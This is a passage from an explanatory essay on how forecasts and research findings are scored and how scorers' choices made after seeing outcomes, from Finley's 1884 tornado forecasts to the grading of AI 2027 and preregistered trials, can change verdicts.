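$$-\ln P(\text{date})=-\ln P(\text{after 2035})-\ln P(\text{date}\mid\text{after 2035})$$

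If no landing has happened by 2035, a forecaster who gave a 20% chance of one by then gets a penalty of 0.22, and one who gave 60% gets 0.92. The scorer adds the rest of the penalty when the landing happens. Until then, the ranking favours people who predicted a long delay, and someone who said the landing would never happen has a perfect score.

An organiser can also divide a long wait into stages by asking people today to predict what forecasters in 2035 will say about the year 2100. Each person then gets a score in 2035 instead of 2100. If the later forecasters are honest and know everything that today's forecasters know, a person's best prediction of their forecast is her own current probability. But if she expects them to be too optimistic, she can expect a better score by reporting a more optimistic forecast than she believes.

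## Choosing the cases and the measure after the outcome is known

Even when everyone agrees on what happened, a scorer can change a forecaster's grade by choosing which cases to count and which measure to use. Once the outcomes are known, the scorer can also see whom each choice favours. Meteorologists have argued about this since 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his tornado forecasts.

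### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, usually twice a day, Finley forecast whether conditions in each of eighteen districts favoured tornadoes. The table comes from *The Finley Affair* (1996), the meteorologist Allan Murphy's history of the dispute that followed.

| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
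| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. According to *Finley Tornados*, a page by the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, some districts scored 100% for all three months, which a district could do by having no tornadoes and getting no warnings.

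Gilbert proposed a score that ignores the quiet cases Finley got right and subtracts the hits he would have made by luck. With 100 warnings and 51 tornadoes in 2,803 cases, luck alone should produce about 1.8 hits. Gilbert divided the remaining hits by all the cases with a warning or a tornado, again without the lucky ones:

$$\frac{28-1.8}{28+72+23-1.8}\approx 0.22$$

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce instead took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of quiet cases in which he had given a warning:

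$$\frac{28}{51}-\frac{72}{2752}\approx 0.52$$

Someone who never forecasts a tornado gets zero on both scores, so Finley does better on both. But the two scores can rank other forecasters differently. Suppose a forecaster who warned more readily had issued 500 warnings and correctly forecast 45 of the 51 tornadoes. The table also includes a forecaster suggested by Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, who drops about half of Finley's warnings by tossing a coin.

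| Forecaster | Percentage correct | Gilbert's score | Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never forecasts a tornado | 98.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Finley, with half his warnings dropped | 97.4% | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Finley | 96.6% | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Nervous forecaster | 83.6% | 0.07 | 0.72 |

Each measure has a different winner. Discarding half of Finley's warnings at random raises his percentage correct, though it halves the number of tornadoes he correctly predicts.

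The measures give different results because they weight mistakes differently. Percentage correct counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad. Peirce's score counts a miss as 54 times worse, because there were 54 quiet cases for every tornado. Among these four forecasters, Finley does the least harm if a false alarm is between about 4% and 39% as harmful as a missed tornado. If false alarms are less harmful than that, the nervous forecaster is better, and if they are more harmful, it is best never to issue a warning. Nichols, another participant in the debate, argued in 1890 that a weather service should be judged by its value to the community. A scorer who follows his advice should estimate the harm from each kind of mistake before seeing who wins, and publish the whole table so that readers for whom the harms differ can work out which forecaster is best for them.

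Finley's grade also depends on how many easy cases the scorer includes. One critic, Hazen, distinguished between any day of the year and the fifty or so days when tornadoes are very likely. Suppose a scorer had left out nine-tenths of the cases where Finley correctly forecast no tornado, because nobody would have expected one. The same forecasts would then score 76% correct instead of 97%, and his Peirce score would fall from 0.52 to 0.34.

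Scorers also disagreed about how to score near misses. For Finley's forecasts of June 1885, Curtis divided the hits by the number of cases with a warning or a tornado and got 0.21. When he also took the neighbouring districts into account, he got 0.40. Hazen gave credit according to a tornado's distance from the centre of the district and got 0.49. A forecast surely deserves some credit when a tornado strikes just over the boundary, but these allowances roughly doubled the grade. In 1889, Clayton accepted that scorers need some latitude and asked them to state in advance exactly how much.

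### The forecaster's dilemma

Most people pay attention to forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, but a higher court later cleared the scientists. Newspapers likewise celebrated the economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis after it happened.

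If a scorer examines only the disasters, a forecaster scores best by always predicting one. Finley correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, but someone who forecast a tornado in every district every day would have been right about all 51. A skilful forecaster who sometimes predicts no disaster will therefore look worse than someone who always predicts one, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

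They show the same effect with numerical forecasts. In their simulation, the outcome averages zero and is partly predictable. The first forecaster makes the best possible use of the predictable part, the second always forecasts zero, and the third adds 2.5 to the first one's forecast. The table gives their mean squared errors over 10,000 cases.

| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
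|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always says zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Best possible plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The third forecaster is by far the worst overall but scores best on the extreme cases. Extreme outcomes are usually due partly to unforeseeable bad luck, so even the best forecasts of them tend to be too low. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcome more predictable, luck mattered less and the best forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too.

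For a yes-or-no event, a short calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose the scorer multiplies the Brier score by $w_1$ if the event happens and by $w_0$ if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* has an expected score of

$$w_1\,q\,(1-p)^2+w_0\,(1-q)\,p^2$$

Its slope in *p* is $-2w_1q(1-p)+2w_0(1-q)p$. Setting this to zero gives her best report:

$$p=\frac{w_1\,q}{w_1\,q+w_0\,(1-q)}$$

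This equals *q* only if the two weights are the same or she is certain. The logarithmic score gives the same formula, which is the yes-or-no case of a general result that Lerch and colleagues cite. For a forecaster who believes a flood has a 10% chance, the best reports are as follows.

| Weight on floods compared with non-floods | Best report |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10% |
| 5 times | 36% |
| 10 times | 53% |
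| Only floods count | 100% |

The last row shows the forecaster's dilemma. Scoring only the floods gives non-floods a weight of zero, so the forecaster gets her best score by forecasting a flood with certainty, whatever she believes.

Selecting cases by the forecast is safer, and scorers check calibration this way. But it can fail when two forecasters compete. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency testing whether system B forecasts heavy rain better than system A. B's developers can see A's forecast before they issue their own. The agency scores the squared error only in selected cases.

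| Cases the agency scores | How the developers can exploit the rule |
|---|---|
| At least 20 mm fell | B forecasts as if it were certain that at least 20 mm would fall |
| A or B forecast at least 20 mm | B raises its forecast to 20 mm whenever it expects 20 to beat A's forecast |
| A or B forecast at least 20 mm, or that much fell | B does the same, and otherwise forecasts 19.9 mm |
| A forecast at least 20 mm | A keeps its forecasts below 20 mm, so no comparison takes place |

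Glahn (2005), in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future*, argues that a scorer who selects cases by some condition should apply the same condition to all the forecasters being compared. This requirement is necessary, but the developers can still exploit all four of these rules even though the rules meet it.

### Giving extremes more weight

A scorer who cares mostly about extremes can give more weight to questions about them, as long as the weight doesn't depend on the answer. For example, if two forecasters state the chances of more than 10, 20 and 50 mm of rain, the scorer can calculate a Brier score for each question and count the 50 mm question four times.

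| | Careful forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of more than 10, 20 and 50 mm | 40%, 20%, 5% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| Weighted score if 60 mm falls | 4.61 | 0.41 |
| Weighted score if it stays dry | 0.21 | 3.41 |
| Expected score if the careful forecaster is right about the chances | 0.59 | 2.89 |

The alarmist does much better on a day of heavy rain, but his false alarms worsen his score on all the dry days. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, a standard score for forecasts of a quantity, extends this method to every possible threshold. It adds up the Brier scores at all thresholds, using weights that the scorer fixes beforehand.

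Another valid method adapts the logarithmic score. If the outcome falls in the extreme region, the scorer uses the probability the forecaster gave to that particular outcome, and otherwise only the total probability she gave to staying outside the region. How she divided that total among ordinary outcomes doesn't affect her score, but she still loses points for false alarms.

With either method, the best forecaster in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues wins again and the one who adds 2.5 comes last. But when only thresholds in the top 5% counted, the best forecaster scored 0.018 and the one who always gave the long-run average distribution scored 0.019, a much narrower gap than the 0.46 to 0.57 on the unweighted score. Concentrating on rare events leaves less evidence for telling good forecasters apart. In their first tests of statistical power, Lerch and colleagues found that the weighted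 scores were generally no better at distinguishing forecasters than the ordinary ones, so weighting may not help.

### What a single number is supposed to be

Many forecasts consist of one number, such as "8 mm of rain tomorrow". The statistician Tilmann Gneiting has argued that nobody can judge such a forecast fairly unless the forecaster knew whether to give the mean, the median (the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of) or some other quantile. These can be very different numbers.

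Suppose she believes there is a 60% chance of no rain, a 30% chance of 10 mm and a 10% chance of 50 mm. Her median is 0 mm, her mean is 8 mm and her 95th percentile is 50 mm. The table shows her expected penalty for each answer under three measures. The quantile penalty is 0.95 for each millimetre the forecast is too low and 0.05 for each millimetre it is too high.

| Forecast | Absolute error | Squared error | Quantile penalty |
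|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm (median) | 8.0 | 280 | 7.6 |
| 8 mm (mean) | 9.6 | 216 | 4.8 |
| 50 mm (95th percentile) | 42.0 | 1,980 | 2.1 |

All three answers honestly summarise the same belief, and each is the best answer under one measure. A scorer who chooses the measure afterwards can therefore penalise a forecaster for answering a different question from the one the scorer had in mind. A measure is consistent for a target if reporting that target gives the best expected score. Absolute error is consistent for the median, and squared error for the mean. Gneiting's rule, as Taggart explains it, is that the organiser should either announce the measure in advance or name the target and use a measure consistent with it.

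Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasise extremes when forecasters give a single number. Taggart later found one, which is to split a consistent measure into parts for different ranges. For the squared error, let *x* be the forecast, *y* the outcome and *a* the point where the high range starts. Write $x^+$ for the larger of *x* and *a*, and $y^+$ for the larger of *y* and *a*. The part for the high range is

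$$(y^+-a)^2-(x^+-a)^2-2(y-x)(x^+-a)$$

If the high range starts at 20 mm, a forecast of 10 mm on a day when 50 mm falls has a squared error of 1,600, of which 900 belongs to the high range. A forecast of 30 mm on a day when 10 mm falls has a squared error of 400, of which 300 belongs to the high range. False alarms still count, so nobody gains by always forecasting a downpour. When the forecast and the outcome are both below 20 mm, the high-range part of the error is zero.

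Taggart tried this on invented data for two systems with nearly the same overall error. One system was significantly better below the dividing line and the other above it, a difference that didn't show in the overall average.

### Whether one forecaster wins on every proper score

Disputes over the measure matter less if the same forecaster wins under every measure the scorer might pick. A Murphy diagram, named after the historian of the Finley affair, shows whether this is so. It is based on how people use forecasts to make decisions. Suppose someone takes precautions against an event only if its forecast probability is above a threshold θ. She loses θ if she takes precautions and the event doesn't happen, and 1 − θ if she takes none and it does. A low threshold therefore means that needless precautions harm her less than being unprepared.

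The diagram plots each forecaster's average loss for every threshold from 0 to 1. Every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of these losses. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, she does at least as well on every proper score. If the curves cross, each forecaster does better on some proper scores.

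For example, one of the two forecasters discussed earlier gave 99% to each of ten events, and the other gave 75%. Nine of the events happened. The first forecaster did better on the Brier score, while the second did better on the logarithmic score.

| Threshold for taking precautions | Loss from the 99% forecasts | Loss from the 75% forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 80% | 0.080 | 0.180 |
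| 90% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 95% | 0.095 | 0.045 |

At thresholds below 75%, a user takes precautions every time with either forecaster, so the losses are equal. The bold forecaster is better for thresholds between 75% and 90%, and the cautious one for thresholds between 90% and 99%. The curves cross at 90%, which is how often the events happened. Anyone who calls one forecaster better is therefore choosing whose decisions matter. With only ten events, the curves could also cross by chance.

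### Forecasters who answered different questions

A fair comparison is easiest when everyone answers the same questions. In a four-year tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, competitors had to update their forecasts on every open question each day. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) explains that the organisers averaged each question's daily scores before averaging across questions. Otherwise, questions that stayed open for months would have dominated the result. The order of averaging can change which competitor wins.

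| | Score on a 10-day question | Score on a 100-day question | Average by question | Average by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Second forecaster | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

A common set of questions also lets researchers compare groups with different views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people forecast the same AI benchmarks, risk levels and revenues. Half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were about as accurate as those of people who expected such machines later, with no statistically significant difference.

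The organisers revised the answers to some forecasting questions and could not give answers to others. The median forecast for the best score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, was 60%. The organisers first recorded the best score as 66.3% and later as 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. A question about OpenAI's rating of persuasion risks had no answer because the company dropped that category.

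When forecasters choose their own questions, those who pick easy questions get better averages. A common remedy is to compare each forecaster with others who answered the same questions. Suppose Ruth averages a Brier score of 0.05 (lower is better) on questions where other people average 0.04, and Sam averages 0.20 where others average 0.25. Ruth has the better raw score, but she is 0.01 worse than her peers, while Sam is 0.05 better than his. Subtracting other people's scores keeps the rule proper, because a forecaster's report doesn't affect them.

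This adjustment isn't perfect either. Ruth couldn't have beaten her peers by more than 0.04 on such easy questions. Sam may also have looked for questions that attract weak forecasters. Merkle and Hartman say that analysts can instead estimate the missing forecasts or use a statistical model, but the comparison then depends on how closely those estimates match what the forecasters would have said.

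Scorers can also adjust for difficulty by reporting the percentage improvement over a simple forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes that this popular measure isn't proper. With a single question, it fails for the same reason as in the forecaster's dilemma. If it rains on 10% of days, the simple forecast scores 0.81 when it rains and 0.01 when it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers multiplies the forecaster's penalty by about 1.2 on a wet day and by 100 on a dry one. If she believes rain has a 30% chance, she gets her best expected score by reporting about 0.5%. The distortion shrinks when the scorer divides by an average over many days, because one day hardly changes the average. In 1994 Robert Winkler proposed dividing by a weight that depends on the forecast and the long-run frequency but not on the outcome.

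A single forecaster's record over time raises the same difficulty. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes new predictions every year and grades its own from the year before. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses for the latest ten. The 59 earlier predictions included 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. The success rate fell from 53% to 20% counting only full hits, but only from 59% to 45% with half credit for partial hits. These figures don't show whether the forecasters got worse or the questions got harder. The publishers admit that grading involves their own judgment and advise readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

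### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario of how AI might develop through the end of 2027. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, it estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

Their headline figure is about 65%. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, depending on the details, whereas averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the category figures because seven of the fifteen individual predictions are about computing power, and they think other areas are more informative about AI progress. To see how much the choice can matter, suppose seven compute predictions are exactly on pace and eight others, in four categories of two,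 run at half pace. The individual average is then 73% and the category average is 60%.

The authors' reason is sensible, since splitting one subject into seven predictions shouldn't give it seven times the weight. They also published both results and chose the less flattering one as the headline, so they can hardly have been trying to make the scenario look accurate. But the choice changes when readers should expect the scenario's later events. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The table shows when this would happen if the time from April 2025 were stretched to match each pace.

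| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The paper gives late 2027 to mid-2029 for the 65% pace, then moves the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to account for slower expected growth in computing power and the number of researchers.

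The largest dispute over a single measure concerns the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, as estimated by the research organisation METR. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as in the originally published curve, which contained an error. It was 1.04 times as fast as in the corrected curve, which is a central path among those in the April 2025 model where AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. The corrected curve is the better test of the model, but readers in 2025 saw the original, so a grader who wants to know how reliable the published predictions were should use 0.66.

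For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, the forecast's accuracy depends on the date used to measure it. The scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score by then was 74.5%, which is 19% of the predicted gain. By the end of the year it was about 81%, or 69% of the gain. The authors called progress on this benchmark surprisingly slow.

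They also estimated how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research, which they call uplift. A writer at the blog Second Thoughts considered this the most important part of the scenario and objected that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in the comments that the figure was low mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of 2025. Kokotajlo added that uplift had grown about as fast as expected from this lower start. Lifland also said that 17% meant 17% slower than predicted, but that would be 83% of the predicted pace, which doesn't fit with his calling the figure low.

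The original post also gives the lowered estimate as the main reason. Suppose the authors had expected AI's speed-up of research to rise from 20% to 40%, and now think it rose from 3% to 23%. Progress was then 15% of the predicted amount if measured from the original starting point, and exactly on pace if measured from the revised one. The authors can reasonably argue that the first figure is unfair to their forecast of growth, but they did overestimate how useful AI already was. The evidence is also thin. One reader pointed out that nearly all the data came from people's own impressions, apart from a single METR study that timed programmers and found that AI slowed them down.

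Some grades improved soon after the authors published them. The authors had put the growth of the leading company's valuation at 44% of the predicted pace. A few months later Lifland wrote that it was about on trend, because valuations on private markets were close to the trillion dollars predicted for April 2026. OpenAI was worth $852 billion if one counted only officially announced valuations. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at the end of 2025 and moved further ahead afterwards. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the authors now expected advanced AI slightly sooner.

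The authors graded most of the scenario's descriptions as on pace, and readers of AI Futures Project's blog challenged several of those verdicts. One reader took the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently" to mean retraining every day or week, and would have graded it a B or B minus. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario doesn't describe continual learning until early 2027. Another reader asked how the authors could mark predictions about a fictional model called Agent-1 as mostly correct when their own graph implied that no real model was yet as capable.

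A third reader objected to the verdict that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was "on track". The verdict relied on OpenAI and Anthropic raising their risk levels, but Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards. Such a precautionary decision is weak evidence that a model has the predicted ability. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody could grade the scenario's claims about whether models really share their makers' goals, at least until something goes wrong.

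## Fixing the criteria in advance

When the AI Futures Project graded its scenario, it chose how to average the grades after seeing them. It could have avoided this by preregistering an averaging rule when it published the scenario in April 2025.

Criteria fixed before the result is known can't depend on it, but they may still be poor. A forecaster can preregister a criterion so lenient that she is almost certain to meet it, though readers can then see how lenient it is before they learn the result.

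### How open choices produce false findings

Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, so every significant result was a false positive. They then simulated researchers making a few ordinary choices after seeing the data.

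| What the researcher can still choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten people to each group of twenty | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| Outcome and group size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, group size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

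These choices all look legitimate. Simmons and colleagues reviewed about 30 articles from one psychology journal and found that researchers used cutoffs as different as 1,000 and 5,000 milliseconds to discard slow reaction times. Any of those cutoffs is defensible, so a researcher can sincerely argue for whichever one produces a significant result.

With all four choices open, a significant result is very weak evidence that an effect is real. Suppose an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time. With a fixed analysis, a significant result is 16 times as likely if the effect is real than if it isn't (0.80/0.05). With all four choices open, it is at most 1.6 times as likely, even if the experiment always detects a real effect (1/0.607). Someone who gave the effect a 10% chance beforehand should raise that to 64% in the first case and to no more than about 15% in the second.

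Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment whose conclusion had to be false. Students who had listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who had heard an instrumental track, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers then disclosed that they had played a third song to other students, had checked the results as they went along, and had found a significant difference only after adjusting for the age of each student's father.

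A researcher can have this problem even if she runs only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test about health care or one about the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context.

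Suppose a researcher plots her results, sees a clearer difference among the men than among the women, and tests only the men. If there is no effect in either group, she will get a significant result 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²), the same rate as if she had tested both groups and reported the better result. She can truthfully say that she ran only one test, but she would have tested the women instead if their difference had looked clearer.

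Stating the hypothesis in advance isn't enough to prevent this. The psychologist Daryl Bem reported in 2011 that students could sense where an erotic picture was about to appear, and he told critics that he had set out to test exactly that. Gelman and Loken accept his account, but they point out that unusually bad guesses would also have fitted his theory, because arousal might interfere with the students' powers. A general hypothesis can be tested in many ways, so the researcher has to register the test as well.

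Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value is a statement about other data that chance might have produced, so it is fair to criticise people for what they would have done with such data, though they admit this may seem unfair. They add that leaving choices open does little harm when effects are large and measurements are precise.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials, funded by a US government institute, of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all the later trials and their main outcomes in a public database before publishing the results, but had registered none of the earlier trials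 in advance.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a measure related to heart disease other than their main outcome. If their researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported success, depending on how many of the twelve also succeeded on their original main outcome. That range is close to the earlier rate of 57%.

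This is suggestive, but Kaplan and Irvin say their comparison can't show that registration caused the drop. Around 2000, ordinary care for heart patients also improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. Five of the early trials found fewer deaths from any cause, which is hard to achieve by picking a convenient measure, so some of the early successes were probably real. The timing also complicates the case for registration, because 18 of the 25 later trials began before the database opened in 2000, so their researchers must have registered them partway through.

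Some rival explanations fit less well. Kaplan and Irvin found that in both periods about 60% of the trials compared the treatment with a placebo, so the later drugs weren't tested against much stronger alternatives. The later trials did tend to use outcomes that are harder to improve. Sixteen of the 30 early trials used measures such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. But among trials that counted events such as deaths and heart attacks, the success rate fell from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

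Large trials often find no significant benefit from the treatment. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials from many areas of medicine, and only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

### Plans that researchers don't follow

A registered plan protects readers only if someone compares it with the published report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues made this comparison in *COMPare* (2019) for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. In 58 of the trials, they found discrepancies serious enough to warrant a letter to the journal. On average, a trial report included more than five outcomes that were not in the plan and were not disclosed as additions.

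Psychologists have also departed from their preregistered plans without disclosing it. In *Comparing dream to reality* (2021), Claesen, Gomes and colleagues checked every article that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Of the 27 preregistered studies, two followed their plans fully, one disclosed all its departures, and 24 had at least one undisclosed departure.

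Many departures are harmless or even improvements, such as correcting a mistake in the plan. But a reader who trusts the badge doesn't know about them. A vague plan also makes departures hard to detect. For example, a plan to exclude "inattentive" participants lets researchers exclude almost anyone without departing from it.

### Preregistering a judgment

People usually preregister calculations, but they can preregister a judgment in much the same way. The record has to name the judges, give them a rubric (a written list of what to look for), and include examples of borderline cases with their verdicts. Those examples often guide judges better than a definition does, because they show which cases the definition is meant to cover.

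The columnist from the earlier examples could file the following entry. The names are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | The columnist gives a 70% chance that the fishing talks between Country A and Country B will fail in 2027. |
| Purpose | Readers want to know whether the two governments will settle their dispute over quotas this year. |
| Criterion | The talks succeed if both governments sign a written agreement that sets fishing quotas for at least twelve months, by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027. Otherwise they fail. |
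| Evidence | The judges may use anything published by 31 January 2028, including late reports of an earlier signing. |
| Judges | The historians Adams, Brandt and Costa, with Diaz in reserve. None of them may bet on the talks. They don't see the forecast, and each sends in a verdict without consulting the others. |
| Rubric | Did both governments sign the same text? Did they sign in time? Does the text set quotas for at least twelve months? Three answers of "yes" mean success, and any "no" means failure. |
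| Borderline cases | *Failure:* the delegations adjourn without a new date; they sign an accord that covers only inspections; they announce a deal in December but sign it in January. *Success:* they sign in December but a parliament has yet to ratify the text; they extend the old quotas for a year. |
| Disagreement | Two matching verdicts decide. If one judge answers "cannot tell" and the others disagree, Diaz decides. |
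| Annulment | The question is void only if at least two judges answer "cannot tell". The scorer then publishes the score for each possible outcome. |
| Score | Brier score, with the logarithmic score beside it. |
| Changes | The columnist may add dated notes but may not alter this text. If a note changes the criterion, the scorer reports the verdict under both versions. |
| Record | A public registry holds this text, dated 12 February 2027, and a library keeps a second copy. |

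Several lines address problems that have caused real disputes. The separate deadline for evidence would have prevented the argument over Strategy's bitcoin sale, and a dated record would have shown whether Allan Lichtman had changed what his keys predict before the 2016 election. The entry still has gaps. For example, it has no rule for who breaks a tie if Diaz has already replaced another judge.

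The columnist can find some of the gaps by testing the criterion before filing it. She could ask the judges to apply the rubric to ten past negotiations. If they disagree about three, she should rewrite the rubric and add those three cases as examples.

A forecaster who wants to keep a prediction secret can publish a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the text. Changing even one letter of the text changes the code, so when she reveals the text later, anyone can check that she hasn't altered it. But she could also publish hashes of all 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions and later reveal only the correct one. A registry can prevent this by showing how many entries each person has filed.

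### When the registered criterion turns out to be bad

Some registered criteria will prove to be mistakes. The rules of the contract on the North Korean missile, for example, required a confirmation that never came. Keeping a bad criterion gives readers a useless answer, but replacing it restores the freedom that preregistration was supposed to remove.

The best solution is to report the result under both the registered and the revised criteria, and explain why the revised ones are better. The missile forecast was false under the contract's criteria and true under the obvious revision. The result under the registered criteria should come first, because it is the only one that nobody could have chosen with the outcome in mind. The scorer should also apply the revision to every forecaster and to similar past questions, including those where it changes a hit into a miss.

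Simmons and colleagues propose similar rules for experiments. Researchers who drop observations should also report the result with those observations included. If they adjust for something like the father's age, they should also report the result without the adjustment. Either rule would have revealed a weakness that readers could not otherwise see, and the second alone would have exposed the problem with the Beatles experiment.

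### Reporting every defensible choice

Preregistration makes a researcher commit to one analysis, but another researcher might have registered a different one and reached a different conclusion. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect in that direction and nine found no significant effect. The estimated odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for light-skinned players.

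The teams had little reason to prefer either answer, and neither their expertise nor their earlier beliefs explained much of the variation in their results. The variation came mostly from reasonable decisions, such as which of the players' other characteristics to adjust for. If one team had preregistered its analysis, readers would have had an honest answer but would not have known that 28 others were possible.

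In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the defensible options for each analytic choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues introduced the name in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They applied the method to a study that Gelman and Loken also criticise, which claimed that ovulation affects the politics and religious beliefs of single and married women differently. Several of the study's findings were significant only when the data were prepared in certain ways.

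The method also works for forecasts. The table applies it to the two earlier forecasters, one of whom gave each of twenty negotiations a 90% chance of failing and the other a 70% chance. It shows their average penalties, with the 90% forecaster's first, under two scoring rules and four possible ways of ruling on the four arguable adjournments.

| Ruling on the four adjournments | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
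|---|---|---|
| The talks did not fail | 0.25 and 0.21 | 0.76 and 0.61 |
| Each counts as half a failure | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.54 and 0.53 |
| Void | 0.11 and 0.14 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| The talks failed | 0.09 and 0.13 | 0.33 and 0.44 |

The bold forecaster wins in four of the eight cells and the cautious one in three, with one tie. The winner depends on the ruling on the adjournments and hardly at all on the choice of scoring rule. Anyone who wants to settle which forecaster is better should therefore find out what happened in those four negotiations.

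Four cells out of eight does not mean a 50% chance that the bold forecaster is better, because some rulings are more sensible than others and whoever draws up the list can tilt it by adding options that favour one side. The list of options therefore needs preregistering too. In *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, Rubin (2017) treats preregistration and sensitivity analyses, which repeat an analysis under other assumptions, as separate remedies, but a researcher can use both.

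### Two theories of consciousness

Researchers who disagree can also write the criteria together, an arrangement called an adversarial collaboration. The Cogitate consortium did this for two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and the theory's supporters locate consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central role.

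*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan, which leading supporters of both theories helped write. The two sides agreed on what would count as passing or failing before neutral teams ran the experiment. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes how 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and invented symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The teams recorded brain activity with three methods, including electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients.

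| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex distinguished faces from objects, but only one method found which way a face was turned there | The back of the brain held both kinds of information |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | The predicted burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared was missing | Activity lasted as long as the image, as predicted, but information about which way it was turned did not |
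| Which areas work in step? | No link to the prefrontal cortex on the registered measure | No lasting link within the back of the brain |

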